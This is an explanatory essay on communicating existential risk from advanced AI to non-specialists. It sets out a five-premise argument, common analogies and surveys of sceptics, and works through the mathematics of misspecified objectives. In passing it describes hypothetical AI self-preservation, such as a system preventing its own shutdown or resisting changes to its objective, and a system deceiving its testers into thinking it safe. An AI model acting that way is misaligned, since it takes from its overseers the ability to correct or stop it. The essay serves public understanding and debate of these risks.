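# Explaining the Risk from Advanced AI to Non-Specialists: The Main Arguments, the Common Misconceptions and the Strongest Objections

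## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and some of the people who run AI companies, think that future AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to shape, traces this worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about it, *Superintelligence* (2014). Experts have never reached a consensus on the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

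The best-known public version of the argument is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

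The Center wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them. One sentence was enough for that, but it contains no argument. It can be signed by someone who fears that terrorists will design a virus with AI's help and by someone who fears a system that nobody can stop. A listener who hears only the sentence will reasonably ask how any of this could happen.

### The claim and its five premises

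The usual argument is roughly this. Several companies are trying to build AI systems that plan and act better than people in almost every field. Some of those systems will pursue goals on their own for long periods, with nobody checking each step. Nobody knows how to make sure that those goals are the ones people would have chosen. A system that plans better than everyone and has slightly different goals will tend to achieve them, and people may notice the problem too late to stop it. The result could be extinction, or a future in which people no longer decide anything that matters, even if the system doesn't hate anyone.

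Broken into steps that a listener can accept or refuse one at a time, the argument has five premises:

1. Capability: developers will build systems that plan and act better than people in most fields.
2. Agency: some of these systems will pursue goals with little supervision.
3. Mismatch: their goals will differ from what people want.
4. Power: their greater capability will let them get their way.
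5. No correction in time: people will not notice the problem and fix it before it is too late.

The conclusion needs all five premises, and it can be unlikely that all five are true even when each is probable. If a listener gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. With even odds at each step, it falls to about 3 per cent. However, estimating each premise separately, without assuming the earlier ones, and then multiplying gives too low a figure, because the truth of some premises makes others more likely. For example, a system that is good enough at planning to gain power is probably also good at hiding its faults.

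The argument can be stated with more or fewer than five premises. The best-known premise-by-premise version, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), has six. The last is that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, which the list above includes in its conclusion. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a set of simpler claims. Leonard Dung's version has four premises, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

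Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, instead organize the argument around questions, including the easily forgotten one of why anyone would build and release a dangerous system. They answer that some people will not take the danger seriously, that competition between companies and between governments rewards speed, and that a system might look safe during development and become dangerous only in use. They also advise reading the argument as making its conclusion plausible, which is well short of proving it.

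People seldom explain the argument step by step. They use an analogy or a story instead, and each one covers only part of the argument.

| Image | What happens in it | Premise it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | Builders flatten an anthill that is in their way, without any ill will | Mismatch (indifference is enough), and to some extent power | Why people would build something indifferent to them |
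| Gorillas | The survival of a physically stronger animal depends on what people decide | Power | What an AI system's goals would be, and whether its makers could change them |
| King Midas | A king gets exactly what he wished for and finds that he cannot eat | Mismatch | Whether the mistake would be beyond repair |
| Off switch | A system pursuing an objective prevents its own shutdown, because it would fail if switched off | No correction in time | Whether the system has goals of this kind at all |

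None of the four pictures supports the premises about capability or agency. Each starts with something that already has the upper hand or an aim, and shows what follows. They won't help a listener who doubts that such systems will ever exist or who expects them to remain tools. The Midas story even counts against the fifth premise, at least in Ovid's telling, where the god takes the gift back when the king asks.

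### Four terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system far better than any person at nearly all mental work, including planning and persuasion. It would outperform the best negotiator, chemist or general by as much as a calculator outperforms somebody doing long division on paper. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a popular statement of the case from 2019, Russell lists "calculators didn't take over the world" among the dismissals he has met. Calculators are better than people only at arithmetic, so their record is not evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

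Russell gives a fuller answer to the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. He replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but people still have power over them. Bales and colleagues add that the argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. It requires only systems that are very good at the tasks that bring power, an ability they prefer to call "supercapability". The first premise does not strictly require superintelligence either. Bales and colleagues describe two other ways AI systems could gain power: through sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy, and through people handing them control because they are useful.

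An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about some outcome, whereas a tool responds when someone uses it. A website that lists flights to Lisbon is a tool. A program instructed to get a family to Lisbon by Friday is an agent if it buys the tickets, notices a cancellation and rebooks through Madrid without being prompted. "Goal" is used here in a minimal sense. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in that its moves keep tending toward checkmate whatever the opponent does, though nobody thinks it has desires. Bales and colleagues stress that the argument does not require AI to be conscious or to have humanlike desires, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the belief that it does as a common misconception. Whether advanced AI has to consist of agents is disputed. Carlsmith thinks goal-directed systems will be too useful for people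 not to build, while Eric Drexler, whom Bales and colleagues cite against him, thinks very capable AI without goals of this kind is both possible and preferable.

*Misalignment* means that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its makers or users wanted. For example, a video site might set its recommendation system to maximise viewing time, and the system might learn to offer whatever keeps people watching until three in the morning, which they regret the next day. The site's owners may be delighted, so the system is misaligned with its users and perhaps not with its makers. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow the standard to be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Anyone explaining the risk has to say whose wishes they mean. In the extinction argument they are nearly everybody's, and it is difficult to argue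 from cases as mild as the video site to that one.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A plague that killed one person in ten would be horrific but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. To illustrate loss of control, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* uses the coronation of Henry VI, a child king of England whose advisers were far more competent to rule than he was. Unlike a regency, which ends when the child grows up, an existential loss of control would be permanent.

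Writers use the term "existential risk" carelessly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both critics and proponents treat "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as interchangeable, and the paper itself uses "existential" to mean only extinction. Two people can therefore disagree about the size of an existential risk only because they define the term differently.

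### Neighbouring dangers and other arguments

Much confusion in conversation comes from mixing this argument with three other worries about AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, separates them by who, if anyone, is at fault. If a hacker uses an AI system to attack an electricity grid, that is misuse, because the system does what its user asked. If an AI system running the grid overloads a line because it had no information that the line needed repair, that is a mistake, and Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes. If every power company hands its decisions to AI because its rivals have done so, until no engineer could run the network by hand, the harm is structural, with no single culprit. The extinction argument concerns a fourth case, in which a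 system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend does something they would have forbidden and can prevent them from stepping in.

Slow social harm is the hardest of these to keep separate, because people also describe it as "losing control". Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI for decisions until they no longer really make them. They cite a clinical study in which doctors, after several months of working with AI assistance, were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. This kind of harm can happen even if the AI system has no goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people could lose control without any AI system gaining it.

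These risks overlap in practice. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it, as Shah and colleagues point out. Solving one problem also doesn't solve the next. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many techniques for making AI do what people want would plausibly make it more useful to people who want to do terrible things. An explainer can grant all of this, but the distinctions are still worth a minute, because a listener who is thinking about terrorists will hear a reply about misaligned goals as an evasion.

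Nor are the five premises the only argument for existential risk. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which the research group published in 2024, begins with competent agents whose goals do not fit human welfare, and this is nearly the five premises in other words. The remaining nine are:

- the second-species argument, that people dominate other animals through superior abilities and that AI would dominate people in the same way;
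- loss of control because AI systems decide better than people and so end up making most of the decisions;
- loss of control because events move too fast for people to follow;
- people themselves, some of whom, with far more power, might choose futures that others would find catastrophic;
- dangerous technologies that AI would help to invent and spread;
- powerful systems whose inner workings nobody understands;
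- competition that drives everyone to an outcome nobody wanted;
- the sheer size of AI's effects;
- the fact that experts themselves put a real chance on disaster.

AI Impacts warns that these arguments overlap, and several of them support the five premises. The second-species argument supports the premise about power, and the worry about systems that nobody understands partly supports the premise about mismatch.

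Most listeners will nonetheless meet the five-premise version of the argument, with its comparisons to ants and gorillas. Swoboda and colleagues describe AI with misaligned goals as a more prominent concern in the literature than accidents and misuse. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract guests' reasoning from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. Among the pessimists on existential risk, the most common mechanism was a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for people (14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers). The count is a poor guide to expert opinion because one host chose all the guests, but it is a much better guide to what people hear.

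### What a good explanation achieves

The same podcast study gives a reason for stating the premises. About three-quarters of the conclusions that Koçak and colleagues extracted rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. When optimists and pessimists about existential risk contradicted each other, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were over forecasts and over what causes what, while 19 per cent were over current facts and 11 per cent over values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks lasting control is impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable, so arguing that it would be terrible would not settle their dispute. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and about whether a bad failure would leave a second chance. Both questions belong to the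 fifth premise.

An explanation is good if it leaves the listener able to state the argument in words a believer would accept and its best objection in words a sceptic would accept. Agreement would be an odd test of an explanation when the evidence is this unsettled. In 2023 Hadshar concluded, in a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes, that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

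A listener who has understood the argument might say, "They think we'll build systems that plan better than we do and act on their own, and nobody can guarantee what those systems will aim at, so one with a slightly wrong aim could outmanoeuvre us before we fixed it. But people build these things step by step and test them, and a disaster would ruin the company responsible, so the faults ought to turn up while they're still small." That listener is ready to judge the reply that some faults may not appear until a system is in use. Someone who comes away saying that a lot of famous scientists are frightened of robots has learned who signed the statement but not their reasons for signing it.

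## Finding out what the listener already believes

Two people can both say that they aren't worried about superintelligence for quite different reasons. One thinks that a computer would have to hate people before it could harm them, and that computers hate people only in films. This person has misunderstood the argument, which a few sentences can correct. The other thinks that companies will keep building tools because customers want tools. This person understands the argument but disputes its premise about agency, as many AI researchers do. An explainer therefore has to ask what the listener thinks, and why, before choosing what to explain.

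Campaigners have published lists of the misunderstandings they say they encounter. Researchers have asked people who doubt the risk for their reasons, once among the American public and once among AI experts. Most of the reasons the doubters gave are not on the campaigners' lists.

### A typical list of myths

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* is a good example of such a list. The institute is a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

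| Myth | The institute's correction |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI will certainly arrive this century, or certainly won't | Experts disagree, so nobody knows. Forecasters have failed both ways: AI's founders expected significant advances from one summer's work in 1956, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933 |
| Worried people think it is only a few years away | Most of them expect it to take decades at least, but safety research may take decades too |
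| Only people who know little about AI worry | Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook, worries |
| Supporting safety research is hugely controversial | A risk need not be high to justify modest spending, as with home insurance |
| The danger is that AI becomes conscious | A driverless car hurts the person it hits whether or not it feels anything |
| The danger is that AI turns evil | The danger is competence in pursuing goals that differ from ours |
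| Machines can't have goals | A heat-seeking missile has one, in the only sense that matters here |
| The danger is robots | A misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection, and could pay or manipulate people to act for it |
| Machines can't control people | Intelligence brings control: people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger |

The corrections about consciousness, evil and robots are sound. They concern what the argument says, and none of the five premises mentions feelings, hatred or metal bodies. (How harm could come without malice is the subject of the next section.)

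The correction about goals is also right, but it answers a claim that few doubters make. Someone who says that future AI systems will be tools is disputing the premise about agency, not denying that a missile homes in on an engine. People who take the risk seriously argue about that premise too. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists the gaps she sees in the argument for AI risk, whose first step is that superhuman systems would probably be goal-directed.

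The item about worried people's timelines was once fair but is now out of date. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early safety research group, wrote that he, Bostrom and many of their colleagues expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did. But Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release from the Future of Life Institute itself, says that leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. A listener who thinks worried people expect superintelligence soon is now right about many of them.

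One thing is missing from the list altogether. It has no entry on switching AI off, and that doubt turns up in both surveys.

### What doubters in the public say

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. The group showed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement to 1,101 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents said whether they agreed and then briefly explained why. The statement drew disagreement from 342 of them. One researcher sorted their comments by theme, counting each comment under every theme it explicitly raised, and a second reviewed the sorting.

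The most common reason, given in 36 per cent of the comments, was that other things mattered more, often climate change. Another 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent said that AI was not a threat yet. About 9 per cent said that AI would stay under human control, and about the same share mentioned its benefits. Five per cent thought AI couldn't do such harm, usually because it isn't sentient or has no emotions. Three per cent brought up science fiction, and two of the 342 people pointed out that AI has no body.

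The misconceptions about feelings, films and robots account for little of this scepticism. Together, those three themes cover at most 8.5 per cent of the comments, assuming none fell under more than one. An explainer who opens by telling people to forget the Terminator is therefore answering fewer than one doubter in ten. Koçak and colleagues found something similar among podcast guests, only two of whom attributed the fear of AI to a century of stories about robot takeovers.

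The misconceptions may be more common among people who *agree* with the statement. Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse these people's comments, but noticed that many simply repeated that AI was a risk. Some of them could have the film's version of the risk in mind, so it is useful to ask listeners who agree what risk they are picturing.

The statement's wording probably drew out some of the complaints about priorities, because it names pandemics and nuclear war, and many respondents replied that AI was not as bad as nuclear war. Rethink Priorities points out that a person can reject that comparison and still want something done about AI. Complaints about priorities were much more common among respondents below the median age (43 per cent) than above it (28 per cent), though that result came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real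 and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers also tend to dismiss existential risk as speculative, and that they moved away from it at the Paris AI summit after two years of international meetings focused on safety. A later section considers whether the warning distracts from present harms.

Many respondents who answered "not yet" seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now. One recalled writing a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984, and another couldn't get Siri to take dictation properly. Their conclusion follows only if they also believe that AI won't become capable of causing extinction for a long time, or that people will have time to react once it does. Someone with the first belief disputes the premise about capability, at least for the near future, and someone with the second disputes the premise about correction. Asking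 "When would you start worrying, and would that leave enough time?" usually shows which belief the listener holds.

The comments about control were also mixed. Several people wrote that AI does only what people program it to do. This is mistaken, because developers train current systems on examples rather than writing them line by line. Others predicted that regulation would keep AI safe, which could be right. One person didn't see why somebody couldn't just shut the computer off, a fair question covered in the section on the off switch.

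All these figures need some caution. Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the American population. It also warns that people may invent reasons afterwards for a view they hold on other grounds, in which case answering the stated reason might not change their minds.

### What doubting experts say

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. He chose which objections to ask about by transcribing 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to the standard arguments. He then used a language model to extract the objections and turned the leading ones into nine statements, which participants rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical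 research than the best human scientists.

The doubts that campaigners like to call myths had plenty of support:

- 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about;
- 37 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives;
- 35 per cent agreed that people can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly.

At the same time, 51 per cent of the experts expected drives toward self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Forty-three per cent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Since these shares total 120 per cent, at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that the warnings go too far and that somebody should work on the problem. An explainer who sorts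 people into believers and deniers will miss those who hold both views.

The answers were also correlated. Experts who expected AI to remain a tool tended to think that they could switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk, and tended to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that drives toward self-preservation will emerge and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) provide some support for this division in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and found a standing debate over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something closer to a humanlike "digital mind".

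The order of an explanation depends on what the listener already believes. The off-switch argument, for example, applies only to a system that has goals. A listener who thinks of AI as a tool will reasonably find the argument absurd until someone gives them a reason to expect AI to have goals.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. He asked experts how well they knew several ideas, including instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract says that only 21 per cent had "heard of" it, which doesn't match the paper's own figures. Experts who knew the idea were less likely to think that future AIs will be mere tools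 (29 per cent against 41 per cent).

This is weak evidence for the suspicion. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23. The paper's conclusion calls the link strong, but a correlation of that size means familiarity is associated with only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. And the most worried participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue, on about equally good evidence, that the worry comes from ignorance of how AI works.

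The survey included a small experiment in which participants rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. The texts were an essay by Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI; Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies; a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*; and, for comparison, a *Wired* news story that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Readers liked Russell's essay best. Participants became slightly more concerned overall, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the texts did not differ measurably in their effects.

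For Field, this suggests that the two worldviews are sturdy and that people find it hard to revise their beliefs. It may also just be what a weak test looks like. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and each spent less than five minutes on it. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect. (Testing whether an explanation worked has a section of its own, with experiments on other audiences.)

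The percentages also don't describe AI experts in general. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 per cent replied. Those already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which he did the work. Unless the sample was very unrepresentative, the survey still shows that these doubts are common among people who build and study AI.

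### Mistakes, disagreements and errors in the other direction

Sorting what listeners say by the kind of answer it needs gives something like this:

| Mistakes about what the argument says | Open disagreements often called myths | Errors in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| It needs AI that hates people | Advanced AI will be a tool with no goals of its own | Doom is certain |
| It needs AI that is conscious | People can always switch it off | Experts agree that it will happen |
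| It needs robots | It is too far away to worry about | Every chatbot fault is a sign of it |

An explainer can simply correct the beliefs in the first column. Those in the second need an argument, and the listener may still disagree after hearing it. The third column lists beliefs held by people who are already frightened. A listener who thinks doom is certain has misunderstood the argument as badly as one who expects evil robots, though a campaigner will be tempted to leave such beliefs uncorrected. Experts disagree, as the two views in the survey above show, and a chatbot that invents a court case isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. The section on real incidents covers what such cases can show, and the section on likelihood covers how far estimates differ.

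Calling something in the middle column a myth tells the listener that the matter is settled, when it isn't. It also invites someone else to call the opposite claim a myth. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* calls the claim in its title a myth, then concedes that nobody can definitively refute it. It argues partly that AI systems are typically useless outside one narrow task, which is no longer true of the chatbots people use every day. Both sides' lists are therefore out of date on timing. Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, from 2016, lists both "We should not be afraid of AI" and "We will be destroyed by artificial superintelligence" as myths, and the experts it consulted contradict each other on whether an AI does only what its makers program it to do.

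Experts also disagree about the top misconception about catastrophic risk. Among the answers Field prints, one names the belief that people can turn off misbehaving AIs, another the belief that catastrophe can be ruled out, and a third the belief that AI will eventually act in a way that destroys humans, so at least one expert is describing another's considered opinion as a misconception.

The middle column also includes people who have thought about the question. Etzioni (2016), then the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, counted superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI but rejected the prediction that it was on the foreseeable horizon. Telling him that the argument isn't about robots would not have answered his objection. Clearing away misunderstandings also doesn't show that there is a danger. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from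 artificial intelligence* (2014) then discusses whether anyone should worry, and reports that AI scientists were divided over whether human-level AI would be good or bad for humanity.

A speaker can be firm about these disagreements without using the word "myth". In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio explains why the doubters' arguments don't convince him. He thinks many of them are intuitions with no chain of reasoning behind them, and with so much at stake he would want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. A sceptic can answer that the people predicting something unprecedented should provide the evidence. A listener can follow both sides of this argument about the burden of proof.

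The columns sort beliefs, but the same words can express different beliefs. "We can switch it off" may come from someone who pictures one computer with one plug, or from an engineer who thinks that companies will build and test reliable shutdown systems. The person picturing one computer may only need to learn that an AI can run as many copies in different data centres, while the engineer needs the full argument. The explainer can't tell which person they are talking to until the listener says why they believe it.

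### What corrections can do

For beliefs that really are mistakes, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) collects psychologists' findings on corrections, mostly from other subjects such as climate change. Baum prefers prevention because false information is hard to remove. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals caused a fire, then learn that there were no chemicals. They accept the correction but still blame the chemicals when asked about the fire. One method of prevention is inoculation, which means warning people about a false claim, and explaining why it is false, before they meet it. An explainer could say at the outset that news stories about AI risk often carry pictures of armed robots, but that the argument doesn't involve any.

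Baum advises against messages of the form "X is false" because of a "backfire effect", in which hearing that a claim is false strengthens belief in it. This part of the paper needs updating, since later attempts to reproduce the effect have mostly failed. Explainers can name a misconception in order to correct it, but a bare denial leaves the listener with nothing to replace the old idea.

Baum also makes the error described above. He counts a claim as misinformation if it later turns out to be false, even when nobody can yet tell. His example is a dispute between Bostrom, who fears that an AI system could trick its testers into thinking it safe, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expects testers to find the faults before a system is clever enough to hide them. For any given system one of them is wrong, so on this definition one of them is spreading misinformation. The definition is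 awkward because the paper also recommends damaging the reputations of people who misinform. Baum's own target for that treatment, the psychologist Steven Pinker, had made a plain factual error. He had written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI, when a survey had counted 45 such projects.

Climate campaigners can tell people that scientists agree about global warming, which makes people across the political spectrum more likely to accept it. Explainers of AI risk can't use this method because AI experts don't agree about the risk.

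Other advice in the paper carries over better. People resist information that threatens how they see themselves or the world, so Baum suggests first acknowledging what they care about. An AI researcher may hear talk of extinction as an attack on the field, so an explainer might begin by saying that the field does impressive and useful work. Baum gives the same advice for talking to people worried about AI, some of whom have built their lives around the danger and would find it hard to hear that it is small.

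What educators call refutational text states a misconception, explains why it is wrong, and then says what is true and why. In a meta-analysis that Baum cites, it corrected students' misconceptions about science better than any other method, though it takes more time and attention than a television interview allows. For a listener who thinks that the danger has to involve robots, it might run: "You might expect something without a body to be harmless, because it can't pick anything up. But a fraudster can empty your bank account from another continent by typing and by talking people into things. The worry is about software that does that sort of thing far better than any person, though people disagree about whether such software could gain real power."

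## Explaining how harm can come without malice

In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking took questions on Reddit. One questioner said that people saw his ideas as a belief in "Terminator-style" evil AI, and asked how he would put them himself. According to The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, he answered that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone running a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate ants but will still flood an anthill if it is where the water will rise.

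Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher at the institute later renamed MIRI, had made the point more bluntly in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Yudkowsky's version treats people as raw material, rather than as something in the way like Hawking's ants. A listener may object that the world has plenty of other atoms, which is fair if the version is taken literally. Caplan (2016), an economist whom Yudkowsky had challenged to say which step of the argument he denied, reproduces a later version that is less open to this objection. In it, a system that makes paperclips would give up resources it could have used if it left people alive (an opportunity cost). People's bodies are a tiny part of what it would give up, so the land, water and electricity they live on make a better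 example.

### The anthill in numbers

The ants and the atoms both illustrate a system that is very good at finding plans that score highly, and whose plans also affect something the score gives little or no weight.

Suppose that a piece of software compares two plans for Hawking's dam. One yields 100 units of electricity and spares the anthill, and the other yields 101 and floods it. If the software counts only electricity, it picks the flood. If it also values the anthill at half a unit, the plan that spares the ants scores 100.5, and the flood still wins. The ants are safe only if the software values their home at more than 1 unit. (At exactly 1 the plans tie.)

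Even a planner who is mildly fond of ants will flood the anthill if the gain outweighs that fondness. An explainer who says the danger is indifference therefore slightly understates it, because a little concern may not prevent the harm.

A more capable planner could be more or less dangerous to the ants. It might discover a third plan that yields 110 and floods the anthill, in which case a concern for the ants worth 5 units, which was enough before, would no longer protect them. But it might also discover a way to get 109.9 while going round the ants, and then a concern worth a fifth of a unit would be enough. A sceptic can therefore reasonably argue that a very capable system might give up almost nothing by sparing people, so it might not have to value them much. It would still have to value them a little, though, and the anthill example doesn't show whether it would.

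### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Russell described the general pattern in a 2014 comment, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. When a system optimises something with *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach the airport as quickly as possible. Its passenger might arrive covered in vomit, and in legal trouble if the car ran anyone over on the way.

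Russell wrote that this happens "often", and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when it does in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their mathematical model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and would like more of each, but resources are limited, so the features can't all keep increasing. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*), and the robot then raises its score on that objective as far as it can.

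Their example is a website that ranks posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The site's value to them is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four numbers may not add up to more than 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Here is one path that obeys these rules, with invented figures for the start:

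| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Value to designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout. The designers gain at first and then lose more than they gained. If they had checked only at the midpoint, they would have thought the system a success. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall for the designers whichever two features they put in the objective.

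Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted feature ends at the lowest value it can take. Suppose the system had settled while diversity was still above its minimum. It could then give up a little diversity, use the freed attention to raise revenue, and score higher, so it hadn't settled.

This is not alarming by itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result "may not even be suboptimal", because an omitted feature may be harmless even at its minimum. For example, if nobody tells the dam planner about the flower beds at the visitor centre, the centre will have no flowers, which does no harm.

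Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss eventually exceeds any limit. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns, where each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before, help to meet this condition. The second is that an omitted feature can fall so far that its loss outweighs everything the robot gains elsewhere.

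An explainer who cites this mathematics should also state its assumptions, which are that the omitted features get no weight, that they compete with the other features for the same resources, and that the robot optimises as far as it can. The first assumption matters a great deal. If the website's designers include diversity and well-being in the objective but give them half the weight they deserve, the site is still worth about 19 out of a possible 20, and hardly anyone would notice the mistake.

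That result casts some doubt on the popular claim, made by Torres, that getting a superintelligence's values 90 per cent right may not be enough. Torres compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, which doesn't reach a person 90 per cent like the one you wanted. The comparison fits a system that lacks a value better than one that gives a value slightly the wrong weight. However, the dam involves all-or-nothing trade-offs, unlike the website's gradual ones. If an anthill is really worth 1.5 units and the planner values it at half that, the planner floods it. So whether a small error would be fatal depends on which kind of trade-off a powerful system would face, and we can't tell that from either example.

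Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot leaves every omitted feature unchanged, any gain in its score is a real gain. This is difficult to arrange because the list of things to leave alone is long and nobody has a complete one. Alternatively, people can revise the objective at regular intervals. In the model, this works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere when they change its objective. People who accept the fifth premise, that nobody will correct the problem in time, expect at least one of these conditions to fail.

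### Why the argument doesn't need consciousness

A machine does not have to become conscious to be dangerous, though a few listeners think it does. Russell says in the same comment that the main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". By quality he means how well a system's actions can be expected to serve its objective, which presumably comes from a human designer. A decision can serve that objective very well and still ruin everyone who lives in the valley. The dam software chooses 101 over 100 whether or not it experiences anything.

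Some sceptics think a system without feelings couldn't pursue anything. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made this argument by quoting the science writer Michael Chorost, who held that an AI without feelings would be unable "to want to do anything". Torres replies that a bulldozer needs no feelings to wreck a city once someone has wedged its throttle forward with a shoe. The example shows that harm doesn't require feelings, but it is a poor model of the danger because a bulldozer keeps going in a straight line until something solid stops it. The chess program from the first section is a better model because it adjusts its moves to its opponent's.

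None of the five premises depends on whether an AI system could be conscious. That is still a serious question, partly because the answer would affect how people ought to treat such a system.

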